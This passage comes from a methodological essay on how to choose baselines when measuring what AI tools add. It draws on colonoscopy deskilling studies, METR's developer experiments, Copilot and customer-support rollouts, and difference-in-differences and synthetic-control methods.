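-3.1 = 2.9 - 6.0

An evaluator who had only the concurrent group would see the 2.9-point gain but could not detect the 6.0-point fall.

Only the 6-point fall is clearly larger than chance would produce (95% confidence interval: a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points). By a rough calculation, the intervals for the 2.9-point gain (−1.5 to +7.5) and the 3.1-point loss (−7.5 to +1.3) both include zero. The study shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a result, but it doesn't establish that AI-assisted doctors found fewer adenomas than they used to.

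Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in earlier randomized trials may also have done worse unaided work because they had grown used to AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. If Budzyń and colleagues are right, some of that 8-point gap could come from worse unaided work. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors who did each trial's unaided examinations had used AI before. That check would be worth making, because AI can't have affected the skills of doctors who had never used it.

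### What else changed in those months

Nobody randomized the before-and-after comparison, so *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists time trends, season and a different mix of patients as possible explanations for the fall. One large known change is that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons for an examination. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after it.

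In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the extra work left doctors tired or short of time. This is possible, but the study didn't count screening examinations. A doctor who saw diagnostic patients instead of screening patients may have been no busier than before.

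A change in the patients is a more serious concern, since many of the new ones came from waiting lists. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. After adjustment for sex and for being over or under 60, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were still 31% lower than before AI was introduced. But the records gave no reason for the examination in over a third of cases, so the adjustment can't have removed every difference. Zhou also notes that the paper doesn't explain in detail how it selected patients or report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The four centres each contributed between 197 and 201 examinations to the period before AI, which is surprisingly even.

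Detection fell from 39.7% to about 28% at the centre with the highest starting rate, but only from 21.7% to about 21% at the centre with the lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell most at the best centres, but it should also have raised rates at the weakest centres, and those fell slightly too. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 among the 14 male doctors, and the men's drop is small enough to be due to chance. It is hard to see why AI would have affected the two groups so differently.

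The researchers now describe their evidence more cautiously, and I think fairly. They first told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In their reply to several letters, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that trials are needed to find out whether the effect is real.

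Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that doctors practise less of what the tool does well and turn their attention to other parts of the job. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Both would lower the concurrent baseline equally, but old habits might return much sooner than lost skill once the AI was gone.

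### What later studies found

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it doesn't need a laboratory test.

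| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, who are more like the Polish doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting fall as large as the one in the Polish study (0.69) is therefore unlikely, though the two studies measured different things.

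The trial doesn't contradict the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. In their own before-and-after comparison, the inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first. Doctors would normally improve in that time, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

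A Japanese study is closer to the Polish design. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, describe a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Its doctors worked in both kinds of room, and their detection rate without AI did not decline. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the same group suggests that doctors may have learned from the AI and so found more adenomas when working without it. If so, the concurrent baseline was too high, and comparing the two kinds of room would understate how much AI had helped. But doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons.

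AI can thus make unaided work better or worse, and the concurrent comparison doesn't show which. The later studies make a large, lasting loss of skill seem less likely, but they don't show whether doctors do worse on days without AI while they still use it on other days.

### Two experiments with software developers

AI may have changed how well people in the Polish study worked without it. Among software developers, it has also changed who is willing to work without it, and on which tasks. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when it repeated an experiment.

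*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the original experiment. Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They described each task and estimated how long it would take before learning whether they could use AI for it, which was decided at random. Since every developer did some tasks with AI and some without, a fast developer couldn't make one group look better.

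In the METR uplift study, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed this result, allowing for how much effects usually vary from one trial to another, and put the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79%. The result is therefore weak evidence about developers in general.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR again randomized each task. METR (2026) reports these results:

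| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, ten of the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it bases this partly on conversations with them. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the refusals.

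Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

### How refusal biases the result

Suppose all of a developer's tasks take equally long without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half, so the true average saving is 35%. The developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI saves the most. Of every 100 tasks, 50 of the first kind and 25 of the second enter the trial:

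measured saving = (50 × 10% + 25 × 60%) / 75 = 26.7%

If the developer withheld all the tasks with large savings, the trial would measure 10%. Random assignment can't prevent this, because it only makes the groups within the trial alike. The 26.7% is correct for the tasks that entered but too low for the developer's work as a whole, and a larger trial would only measure the wrong average more precisely. The estimate is also too low when the developers who gain most from AI refuse to join.

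METR therefore considers its late-2025 estimates a likely lower bound. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, but in the early-2025 experiment they thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) partly tests this assumption. AI reduced task time by 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This suggests that developers had some ability to predict where AI would save more time, but TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after trying alternatives and gives no margins of error. TFD also calculates that the total saving would be about 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing and had large savings, but presents this as a rough illustration, not a best guess.

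After random assignment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was, and AI would look less useful. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran also found it hard to say how long the task had taken them.

Another bias could work in the opposite direction. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers have become slower or less patient without AI, as may have happened to the Polish doctors, tasks done without it now take longer than they did before AI, and the trial would count the extra time as a benefit of AI. The estimate is therefore less certain to be a lower bound on how much AI has helped since developers began using it, though it may still be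 a lower bound on how much time they would lose by giving it up now.

### What the remedies cost

One of the improvements METR lists for its experiments is a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay. Someone who won't give up AI for months may agree to do without it for a few days. But going back to $150 an hour would triple the cost of the developers' time, and a short trial can't show whether code written with AI causes trouble later.

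Assigning everyone the same tasks prevents developers from withholding tasks of their own. But the evaluator then has to choose tasks that represent real work, and developers may gain less from AI on a project they know well than on an unfamiliar assignment. People also remember tasks they have already done. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes testing each new model on the same 50 one-hour tasks with different engineers, for roughly $10,000 per model.

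Giving everyone the same task doesn't by itself make people willing to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. The pilot randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same model-training program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Using the older model as the baseline suits a decision about upgrading, though the pilot covers only one task.

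*Randomizing developers* instead of tasks would mean that each person uses AI for all of their work or none of it. Developers with AI would have no reason to hold tasks back, but those without it might still put off unpleasant tasks until the trial ended. METR would therefore need to collect everyone's task list before assigning developers to groups. METR expects more refusals with this design, because people would risk losing AI for all of their work rather than half.

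Randomizing developers instead of tasks would also make the estimate less precise. The second experiment had about 14 tasks per developer. If the correlation between one developer's task times were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6, and 800 tasks would provide about as much information as 220 independent ones. Randomizing tasks largely avoids this loss because it compares each developer's work with and without AI.

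METR also suggests using questionnaires, records of ordinary work and tests of AI agents working alone. These are easier to carry out, but none of them involves randomly assigning people to work without AI.

No remedy fully accounts for changes in which tasks people choose to do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in the value of the work, and shows that they can differ greatly. For example, a developer may use AI to build a tool that nobody would have built by hand. Comparing the time it takes to build with and without AI gives an enormous saving, but without AI the developer would have spent the time on something else.

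A short, well-paid trial that randomizes developers' own tasks is probably the best of these designs for a firm that wants to know what AI adds to their current work. The firm should ask for each developer's full task list in advance, record which tasks the developers leave out, and report how many people refused to join.

### When to use a historical baseline

The choice depends first on the decision. In colonoscopy, three decisions require three different kinds of unaided work:

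| Decision | Compare AI-assisted work with |
|---|---|
| Whether a clinic that has never used AI should adopt it | Unaided work by doctors who have never used it |
| Whether to postpone examinations when the AI is down for a day | Unaided work by doctors who normally have it |
| Whether to remove the AI permanently | Unaided work some months after doctors lose it |

A concurrent baseline suits the decision about a day without AI. It also suits the adoption decision if the comparison group has never used AI. In that case, it is better than a historical baseline because both groups face the same patients, season and rules.

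A historical baseline is better when almost everyone now uses AI, or when those who still work without it are unusual. It needs records from before the AI arrived that measure the outcome the same way, preferably over several periods so that any existing trend is visible. The effect must also be large compared with ordinary changes between periods. The Polish study had only one three-month period before AI, so it couldn't show whether 28.4% was normal for those clinics.

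METR used the past as a baseline when it examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Other things had changed besides AI, but METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

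The best evidence combines past records with a group from the same period that has never used AI. Suppose a fifth Polish clinic had no AI, and its detection rate fell by 4 points over the same months because the mix of patients changed. The other clinics' rate would then probably have fallen from 28.4% to about 24.4% without AI. Against that baseline, their unaided detection rate fell by only 2 points, and their 25.3% rate with AI is a gain of 0.9 points instead of a loss of 3.1.

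## Holdout groups and staged rollouts in deployed products

METR had to persuade developers to work without a tool they already used. A company that launches its own AI product decides who gets it and when, so it can set up a comparison group before people start relying on it. It can withhold the product from a random share of users, encourage a random share to try it, or release it in stages.

### Keeping some users on the old version

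Companies often neglect holdouts because product teams usually test each new version of an AI feature against the current one. *The Missing Arm* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes a case in which an early test shows that the AI raises engagement by 4%, and every later test compares two versions that both contain it. Eighteen months later the users and the model have changed, and nobody knows whether the product is still better with AI than without. Adding up the gains from each test tends to overstate the total gain, because teams ship the versions that did best in testing, and some of those were just lucky.

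The post cites advice to keep 1% to 2% of users in a long-running holdout. A holdout this small can still be useful because precision depends mainly on the number of people in the smaller group. In a product with a million users, a 1% holdout contains 10,000 people and gives the same precision as splitting 39,600 users evenly between two groups. If about half of users complete some task, the margin of error on the difference in completion rates is about one percentage point. A product with 20,000 users would have only 200 people in a 1% holdout and a margin of about seven points, so it needs to hold out a larger share.

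The company also has to put the same share of new users into the holdout, or the holdout will gradually become a group of long-time customers. As in a trial, it should keep counting people who leave.

### Encouraging people to use a tool

If a product is already open to everyone, the company can randomly choose who gets an invitation, a reminder or a training session. In this *encouragement design*, the evaluator compares the outcomes of everyone who was encouraged with those of everyone who wasn't, then divides the difference by the difference in use between the two groups, as in the correction for contamination. If a training session also taught better working habits, the result would be biased because the estimate of the AI's effect would include the benefit of those habits.

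Microsoft's test of GitHub Copilot shows that inviting people to use a tool can have little effect on how many use it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September 2022 the company emailed a sign-up invitation to a random half of 1,746 developers and withheld Copilot from nearly all the rest. Only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. In May 2023 Microsoft gave everyone access because people in the control group were asking for it. By January 2024, 75.6% of the invited group had adopted Copilot, compared with 64.0% of the control group.

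If a company had only sent emails encouraging developers to use Copilot, without withholding it from anyone, the gap in use between the two groups might have been like the last one, 11.6 percentage points. If Copilot raised a user's output by 26%, the encouraged group would then produce only 3% more than the other group. The trial would need about 74 times as many developers as one in which everyone followed their assignment.

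### Releasing a tool in stages

Companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once. If they choose the order at random, the people still waiting form a comparison group, and nobody waits longer than the rollout would have required anyway. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called staged rollouts an underused and inexpensive source of evidence for this reason. Athey and Imbens (2018) proved in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that when the rollout dates are random, the standard analysis gives an unbiased estimate of a particular weighted average of the effects.

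More often, managers choose who goes first, and the groups differ from the start. *Difference-in-differences* allows for this by comparing changes instead of levels:

effect = (AI group after - AI group before) - (comparison group after - comparison group before)

Suppose support agents who get an AI go from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.6, while agents without it go from 1.7 to 1.9. The estimated effect is 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4 problems an hour. The baseline is 2.2, the AI group's starting level plus the comparison group's improvement.

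The method relies on *parallel trends*. Without the AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average:

E[Y(0) after - Y(0) before] in the AI group = E[Y(0) after - Y(0) before] in the comparison group

Nobody can observe the AI group's Y(0), its outcome without the AI, after the AI arrives. Evaluators can instead assume that it would have moved in parallel with the comparison group's outcome. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021) explain in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that evaluators can partly test this assumption by checking whether the groups' outcomes moved together beforehand. But the outcomes might still have diverged later without the AI, for example if the manager who handed it out also gave those agents easier customers.

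The parallel trends assumption also depends on whether change is measured as an amount or a percentage. The comparison group rose from 1.7 to 1.9, or about 12%. If the AI group would also have improved by 12%, its baseline is 2.24 rather than 2.2. The difference is small here but grows when the groups start far apart.

### Customer support in 2020 and 2021

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used a staged rollout to study 5,172 agents who answered technical questions for a large software company. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Two trainers had to teach all the agents in small groups, and the budget limited the number of users, so members of the same team got access at different times.

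Customer-support agents with the AI solved 2.5 problems an hour, which was 0.8 more than agents who never got it and 0.5 more than the same group had solved before. Both differences overstate the AI's effect, because the agents who got it were already faster than the others (2.0 problems an hour against 1.7) and because agents improve with experience. After allowing for differences between agents, months of experience and changes that affected everyone, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%.

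Output rose most, by 30%, among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. A likely reason is that the tool's developer had trained it to favor the best agents' replies, which those agents already knew how to write.

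Managers chose who was trained first, so they may have favored agents who were about to improve. To check this, the researchers replaced each agent's own start date with the date the AI first reached the agent's team, and found a larger gain of 0.55 problems an hour. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. The company had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 workers, but the researchers did not know who was in its control group, so they had to compare the AI users with all the other agents. With a saved list of the control group, they could have analyzed the pilot as a randomized trial.

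### How the standard regression can go wrong

When people get a tool at different times, analysts commonly fit a regression that allows for differences between people and between months, and estimates a single effect of having the tool. The result can be badly wrong if the effect grows over time. In this invented example, both teams would have kept producing 20 units a month without AI:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
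|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 20 | 22 with AI | 30 with AI |
| Late team | 20 | 20 | 22 with AI |

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that in a case like this the regression averages two comparisons:

- When the early team gets AI: (22 - 20) - (20 - 20) = 2
- When the late team gets AI: (22 - 20) - (30 - 22) = -6

The average is -2, so the AI appears to reduce output even though it helped both teams in every month they had it. The error comes from using the early team as a comparison group in month 3, when its members have the AI and are still getting better at using it.

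AI tools are especially prone to this problem because people learn to use them and developers keep improving the models. Newer methods compare each group only with people who don't yet have the tool. In the example, they could estimate the effect in month 2, but they could do so in month 3 only if a permanent holdout group still had no AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with the newer methods, probably in part because about two thirds of their agents never received the AI during the study.

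### Three experiments with coding assistants

Cui and colleagues had three company experiments, so they could compare difference-in-differences with random assignment. They counted *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to a project.

| Company | Who got Copilot | Effect of use, from random assignment (95% interval) | Difference-in-differences |
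|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Half of 1,746 developers, from September 2022 | 27% more (2% to 53% more) | 8% more |
| Accenture | 61% of 320 developers, from July 2023 | 18% more (19% fewer to 55% more) | 53% more |
| Unnamed manufacturer | All 3,054 developers, in random order, autumn 2023 | 54% more (30% fewer to 138% more) | 2% more |
| Combined | | 26% more (6% to 46% more) | 6% more |

The difference-in-differences estimates compare developers who took up Copilot with those who hadn't, without using the random assignment. If the experimental figures are right, these estimates are far too low or far too high, but the experimental figures are so imprecise that each interval includes the other estimate. Everyone at the manufacturer had access within about six weeks, which left little time to see a difference. The experiments are decent evidence that Copilot increased the number of pull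 requests, but weak evidence about how much.

Newer and more junior developers seemed to gain more, as in customer support, though chance could explain the difference. At Accenture, the share of software builds that succeeded fell by 17%. Copilot was then mainly an autocomplete tool, so these figures are not a sound basis for predicting what current coding agents will do.

### An order to double output

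In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

How much of that was due to AI depends on what the company would have done otherwise. It might have had the order without the AI, the AI without the order, or neither. The early-2025 figure doesn't quite match any of these cases, since some developers were already using AI by then.

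He et al. estimate what AI added while the order was in force. They compare each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Both groups faced the same target. The simplest version gives an increase of 42%. Adjusting for company-wide changes each month reduces it to 22%. Two methods designed for staggered adoption give 14% and 18%, but neither estimate is significant at the 5% level.

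The researchers argue that these last figures are too low, because the methods treat the company's rapid growth in early 2026 as a general trend when much of it came from people getting better with AI. Their preferred estimate, which adds a gain from accumulated use, is 46%. But developers who produce more code also accumulate more AI-written code, so some of that gain may reflect the effect of output on accumulated use. An effect of about 15% to 50% seems plausible, well short of the doubling.

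These figures can't tell us what AI would have done without the order. Output rose by about 10% when the order came, but nobody can separate the order's effect from that of other changes at the time. The order may also have changed what people used AI for. He and colleagues checked whether developers simply split their work into smaller pieces, and found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. This is reassuring, but AI can write long code as easily as short code, so more lines don't necessarily mean more useful work.

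A company could separate the two by randomly assigning teams to four groups. Suppose they produced these numbers of pull requests per developer:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without the order | 20 | 26 |
| With the order | 22 | 40 |

AI adds 6 without the order and 18 with it, while the order adds 2 without AI and 14 with it. Together they add 20. Of that, 12 requires both, so it can't be credited to AI or the order alone.

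### From lines of code to software people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several points between writing code and releasing software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. For developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent (those that work alongside a developer and those that work alone), they estimate these increases:

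| What they counted | Output with AI, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The same tools raised coding activity by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues suggest that people became the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. The company that ordered a doubling had the same problem. Its total pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%.

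More releases don't guarantee more benefit to users either. New apps became more common on three of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of them. A release may now contain more improvements than it used to, though, and the study doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves. A firm that wants to know whether customers are better off should measure what they do with the software, and use the earlier counts to see where work is piling up.

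This study uses a historical baseline. Because many developers use AI without leaving a record, the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Anything else that made programmers more active over that year would therefore count as an effect of AI. The researchers estimate that autocomplete alone increased commits by about 40%. The company experiments with Copilot found a 14% increase, with an interval from 6% fewer commits to 33% more. The two groups of developers differ, but the comparison suggests that the larger figures in the table may be somewhat too high. It does not undermine the finding that the gain gets smaller at stages closer to release.

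### When one person's AI affects someone else

Reviewers who are busy with AI users' pull requests have less time for everyone else's, and less time to write code themselves. This is interference, and it can make a comparison group do worse than it would have if nobody had AI.

Suppose 20% of job applicants in a city find work within a month when nobody has AI. A company then gives an AI application assistant to a random half of them. Their success rate rises to 25%, but the other half's falls to 17% because the two groups compete for many of the same jobs. The trial shows a difference of 8 points between the groups, but the AI raised the overall success rate by only 1 point, from 20% to (25 + 17) / 2 = 21%.

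The 8 points are useful to applicants deciding whether to use the assistant when half of their competitors have it, but would mislead a government deciding whether to pay for it. Neither figure shows what would happen if everyone had the assistant and it no longer gave anyone an advantage over other applicants.

The remedy is to randomize whole cities. Comparing cities where half of the applicants have AI with cities where none do would measure the 1-point gain, and adding cities where everyone has it would answer the government's question. But detecting a difference of 1 point instead of 8 requires 64 times as many applicants. If each city has 500 applicants and the intra-cluster correlation is 0.01, the design effect multiplies that by 6, so the trial would need about 380 times as many.

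Within a company, the equivalent is randomizing teams, as Microsoft did for 1,130 of its developers. Interference can also hide a benefit. A tutorial from freeCodeCamp (2026) describes giving an AI meeting summarizer to half of a product's business accounts and seeing the other half improve too, which could happen if people in different accounts work together. Accounts that work together should go into the same group. For cases where AI users slow the product for others by using up shared computing capacity, another freeCodeCamp tutorial recommends switching the feature on and off for everyone in randomly chosen time slots. That works only if the effects fade quickly, so it would be a poor way to study learning.

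### What it costs to withhold a tool

A holdout is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the tool works. If an AI tool saves each user ten minutes a week, withholding it from 10,000 of a million users deprives them of about 1,700 hours a week in total. If it instead wastes ten minutes a week, the other 990,000 lose 165,000 hours a week until someone notices. A holdout is much harder to justify for a feature that other evidence already shows will prevent serious harm, and a company should release that feature to everyone.

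Withholding AI can also cost workers money. Managers at the customer-support company estimated that bonuses for meeting performance targets made up 20% to 40% of agents' pay. If AI users push those targets up, agents in the comparison group lose income because of an experiment they may not have chosen to join. An employer can avoid this by setting separate targets for each group.

A fixed holdout with an announced end date gives a cleaner baseline than rotating people through the holdout. Rotation would share the burden of going without the AI, but people would bring what they had learned from it into the holdout. When the customer-support AI broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it.

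AI developers have published a few experiments of this kind. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot, and Alibaba built the customer-service assistant that Ni and colleagues studied. Neither company kept a lasting holdout. Alibaba's experiment ran for four weeks, and the company gave the assistant to all its agents the day after it ended. Service was faster and ratings were better, but Ni and colleagues also report that customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, so the ratings alone would have made the assistant look more useful than it was.

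No maker of a general-purpose chatbot appears to have published results from a long-running holdout. Companies may have run them privately, and those that do publish can choose which results to release. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. Cui and colleagues reported a fourth experiment, which Accenture abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. The estimated effect was 39% fewer pull requests, with a very wide margin of error, and including it lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%. Cui and colleagues registered their research publicly only afterwards. If companies registered each holdout's main outcome and end date before launch, outsiders could see which results never appeared.

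## Synthetic controls and estimated baselines

A staged rollout provides a baseline because some people are still waiting for the tool. When a firm, school system or country adopts AI all at once, nobody inside it is waiting, so the evaluator has to find a baseline elsewhere.

Comparing an adopter's results before and after adoption is easy but can be badly misleading. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) lists four software projects that adopted the coding agent OpenHands. Together they went from 151 commits in the six months before adoption to 752 in the five months after, and one project's activity rose 103-fold. The paper warns against treating these figures as effects of the agent. A project about to get busy has a good reason to try a coding agent, so much of the extra work might have happened without it.

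### Building a synthetic control

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) developed synthetic control for cases where no single unit resembles the adopter closely enough but a mixture of several does. Abadie (2021) illustrates the method in *Using Synthetic Controls* with German reunification. A mixture of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands closely tracked West Germany's income per person from 1960 to 1990. The same mixture's income after 1990 is an estimate of what West Germany's would have been without reunification.

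For a firm that adopts AI, the steps are:

1. Choose the *donors*, which are similar firms that have not adopted AI. Use rates or averages instead of totals, because no average of small firms can match a large firm's total.
2. Find the weights that bring the donors' weighted average as close as possible to the adopter's results before adoption. Each weight must be zero or more, and they must add up to one.
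3. Check the fit. If the match is poor, Abadie and his co-authors recommend not using the method.
4. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the same weighted average after adoption. The gap between the adopter and this average is the estimated effect.
5. Test whether gaps as large appear where there was no AI.

Suppose a firm introduces AI in the third year, and we track its customer-satisfaction score:

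| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that adopts AI | 50 | 54 | 63 |
| Donor A | 40 | 44 | 46 |
| Donor B | 60 | 64 | 70 |
| Half A and half B | 50 | 54 | 58 |

The estimated effect is 63 - 58 = 5 points, although the firm's own score rose by 9.

Difference-in-differences would also give 5 here, but the two methods disagree if we add a Donor C that scores 80, 84 and 94. In year 3 the three donors improve by 2, 6 and 10 points, an average of 6, so difference-in-differences with equal weights gives an effect of 9 - 6 = 3. The synthetic control still gives 5, because any mixture of donors that matches the firm's past scores reaches 58 in year 3. For example, three quarters A and one quarter C gives 0.75 × 46 + 0.25 × 94 = 58. The results differ because higher-scoring firms improved more that year, and only the synthetic control accounts for this.

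The ban on negative weights keeps the baseline within the range of what real donors did. Without it, an evaluator could match a firm scoring 30 by taking one and a half times Donor A and subtracting half of Donor B. The evaluator would then be assuming that the pattern among the donors continues down to scores that none of them had.

Two years of past data would be far too few in practice. Every score includes some luck, so with many donors and few periods, some mixture will match the adopter's past by chance and then stop matching. Abadie explains that this risk grows with the number of donors, and *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (2026) proposes a way to choose the donors and their weights together. A simpler safeguard is to fit the weights on the first half of the past data and check whether they predict the second half. The evaluator can also publish the weights before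 seeing any post-adoption results, since the calculation doesn't use them.

### Placebo tests

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the evaluator pretends that each donor in turn adopted AI on the same date and builds a synthetic control for it from the other units. Some donors will match their synthetic controls poorly even before that date, so a large gap afterward is weak evidence of an effect. Abadie and colleagues therefore divide the typical gap after the adoption date by the typical gap before it. If the adopter's gap grows from 0.5 to 5, its ratio is 10, while a donor whose gap grows from 4 to 6 has a ratio of only 1.5, even though its final gap is larger.

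The p-value is the share of all units, including the adopter, with a ratio at least as large as the adopter's. With 19 donors, an adopter with the largest ratio gets a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. With two donors, the p-value can't go below 1/3, so the 5-point effect in the example could easily be chance.

Another test is to run the method as if the firm had adopted AI a year earlier than it did. If the method still finds an "effect", the baseline is unreliable.

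### ChatGPT's launch, country by country

Quispe and Grijalba (2024), in *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development*, compared GitHub activity in 120 countries where ChatGPT was available from its launch in November 2022 with activity in 27 where it wasn't. They analysed the data in three ways. The third, *synthetic difference-in-differences*, weights the countries without ChatGPT so that their combined trend before the launch runs parallel to that of the countries with it, even if the levels differ. It also gives more weight to the pre-launch periods that best predict later activity in the countries without ChatGPT.

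| Per 100,000 people | Baseline average | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code uploads | 742 | +899 | +595 (not significant) | +646 |
| Projects | 1,098 | +1,657 | +465 (not significant) | +205 (not significant) |
| Developers | 527 | +579 | +14 (not significant) | +52 (not significant) |

The countries with ChatGPT were probably already gaining developers faster, since matching on the past cuts the estimate from 579 in the difference-in-differences column to 14. Taken literally, the 579 would mean that ChatGPT more than doubled the number of developers, which is much less likely.

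The evidence for an increase in code uploads is stronger, but a rise of 87% so soon after launch is hard to believe. Countries without access at the time included Russia and China, where war, sanctions or local alternatives to GitHub could have held activity down. The length of the follow-up is also unclear, because Quispe and Grijalba describe 13 quarters of data, but 2,352 observations from 147 countries would be 16 quarters.

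### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban later that month. Researchers studied the effect of suddenly losing the tool by using developers in neighbouring countries to estimate what Italian developers would have done if they had kept it.

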